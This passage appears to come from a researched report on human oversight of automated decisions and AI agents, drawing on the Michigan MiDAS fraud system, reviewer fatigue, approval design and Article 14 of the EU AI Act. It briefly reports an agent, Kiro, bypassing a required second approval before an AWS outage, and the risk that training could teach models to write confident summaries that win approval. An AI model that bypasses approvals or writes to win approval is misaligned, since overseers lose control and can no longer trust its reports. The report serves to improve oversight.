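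*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, which some did to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even a careful person didn't have enough information to judge it. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

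### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency provides a rare comparison between decisions made with and without staff. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used a fixed-rule program called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits fraudulently.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, MiDAS sent claimants a questionnaire when an employer's wage records did not match their claim. It treated a missing reply as intentional fraud after 10 days for people who used email and 14 days for those who used paper. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant wrote that the mistake was unintentional. MiDAS then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. One claimant who had not answered the questionnaire received a bill for $34,475, including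 a penalty of $28,380.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed its fraud findings and reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

Some accounts give 93% instead of 85%, including one by the Associated Press (2017), which compared it with about 44% for cases with staff involvement. The 93% comes from an earlier, partial review reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* says the agency reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings in that review. Because the full review has since been completed, the better comparison is 85% with 44%.

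The difference is weaker evidence for human review than it looks, because the two groups of cases also differed in other ways. Nothing suggests that the agency randomly chose which cases to send to investigators. Staff involvement also included contact with the claimant, according to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), so extra information may explain much of the improvement. The comparison also leaves out 4,955 cases that people had resolved by appealing.

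Staff involvement did not always mean that someone exercised judgment. According to the District Court, staff could decide cases by the same rules as the program, and those rules required a finding of fraud when a claimant did not reply. In one woman's case, an agency witness said an examiner had made the decisions, but the computer records showed automatic changes, seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

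The reasons for the reversals show why many reviewers missed the errors. About halfway through the review of cases with staff involvement, the reversal rate was 47.5%, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. If someone earned $6,000 in January and then lost the job, averaging would show about $460 a week through the end of March and make an honest claim for February look fraudulent. An investigator who applied the same rule would have repeated the program's mistake.

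In another 15% of the reversals, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reached the claimant and learned something new. Only 5% involved people who had not been overpaid. The agency says most people in the reversed cases had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS had no way to judge intent, so these cases needed a person who could ask questions and was free to reach a different conclusion.

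The agency overturned 43,928 fraud findings in total and planned to refund $20.8 million, as MIRS News Service reported in *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). A judge later approved a further $20 million settlement, according to Bridge Michigan.

### Does supervising an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", building on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared to step in when it fails. A clerk who has spent a year only approving refunds may forget how to handle an unusual one.

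They think agents make this worse because users have to pursue their own goals while following a long plan, judging each step and foreseeing its consequences. They also describe a possible feedback loop in training. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, tired users who approve confident summaries could teach a model to write more of them.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine gives users results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorize actions in the middle of a changing plan. They agree that better explanations can help, but note that users rarely study explanations closely and that a wrong one can make a bad action more convincing.

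The evidence that people pay less attention during long sessions is stronger than the evidence that supervising agents erodes their skills over the years. Mitchell and colleagues base the claim about skills mostly on research into other kinds of automation and AI use, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Such research is weak evidence about whether a clerk can spot a bad refund. Their argument is still a good reason for companies to test their reviewers instead of assuming that experience maintains their skills.

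### Fewer decisions and more time

Most of the discouraging results come from reviewers who answered a stream of requests or followed the same rules as the machine. Review could work much better if reviewers saw fewer cases and had the facts they needed and time to think.

Suppose the online shop pays 960 refunds a day worth $48,000, and 2% of that money, or $960, is paid in error. One clerk has eight hours a day to check refunds. If she checks them all, she has 30 seconds for each and catches 15% of the errors. If she spends three minutes on each, she can check only 160 but catches 80% of the errors among them. The 160 largest refunds account for 60% of the money, and errors are as common among them as among the rest.

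| One clerk's day | Time per refund | Wrong payments stopped |
|---|---|---|
| All 960 refunds | 30 seconds | $144 |
| 160 refunds chosen at random | 3 minutes | $128 |
| The 160 largest refunds | 3 minutes | $461 |

In this example, spending more time on each refund doesn't help if the clerk picks refunds at random, because she never sees most of the errors. If she checks the largest refunds, the extra time more than triples the money she saves. Checking all 960 carefully would take six clerks and stop $768 a day in errors. The five extra clerks would together save only another $307 a day, probably less than their wages.

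*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modeling a reviewer who gets tired. Beyond a certain point, sending the reviewer more actions to check makes the system less safe, because each request uses up attention. The study had no human participants, so a company can't use it to decide how many requests to send a reviewer.

### Designing the review

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, recommends matching permissions to risk. Agents could take low-risk actions freely, ask before risky ones and never take certain others. It also recommends checkpoints that let developers undo an action, so that they don't have to catch every problem beforehand. The study doesn't test whether these recommendations improve approval decisions. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude from the incidents they studied that users need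 options between delegating everything and doing everything by hand.

The main weakness of this approach is that someone has to rank the actions correctly, and few companies would have ranked the forum reply that led to Meta's data exposure as risky.

A company can plant errors to check whether reviewers are paying attention. The shop could add 20 fake, incorrect refunds to a clerk's queue each month and use software to block their payment. If she catches 12, her estimated catch rate is 60%, but with only 20 tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. Anthropic's experiment used the same method and showed that a company can test people with a dangerous command without running it.

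Planting errors also makes them more frequent, which may help reviewers stay alert. Airport screening systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags for both purposes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a break, different work or more training when they miss planted errors. They warn that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results to judge performance.

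A second approver helps most if the two people decide separately. If each independently misses 20% of errors, both miss only 4%. If the second approver copies the first one's decision half the time, both miss 12%. Each should record a decision before seeing the other's. Writing down their own answer before they see the agent's also helps reviewers counter automation bias.

The software also has to enforce the second approval. Kiro bypassed it before the AWS outage, according to Wang and colleagues. Amazon's disputed sign-off rule of March 2026 has no published results.

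Reviewers should also be able to disagree with the machine as easily as agree with it. Before Michigan launched MiDAS, a consulting company recommended that an examiner review the program's decisions, according to the District Court. The examiner would have needed a manager's approval only to disagree with the program. That plan was safer than the fully automatic system, but it would have given a busy examiner a reason to accept the program's decision.

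Sampling completed work can reveal a failure that affects many cases. At a reversal rate of 85%, a random sample of 20 of MiDAS's findings would have included about 17 that the agency later reversed. A sample in the first month could have exposed the problem almost two years before the agency switched off automatic decisions. Reviewers would have had to contact claimants and question the wage-averaging rule, because they would have found little wrong if they had checked only whether MiDAS followed its rules. Sampling happens after decisions take effect, so it works better for decisions that can be corrected than for deletions.

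### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse its decisions, and stop it. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, it generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

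Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically meet these demands at every decision. A clerk may be aware of automation bias and still have only 30 seconds to review each refund, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for a list of sensitive uses, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The list includes assessing people's creditworthiness, so it would cover the lender's model but probably not the shop's refund agent. It also includes decisions to reclaim public benefits, but a program like MiDAS might still be exempt because the act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people.
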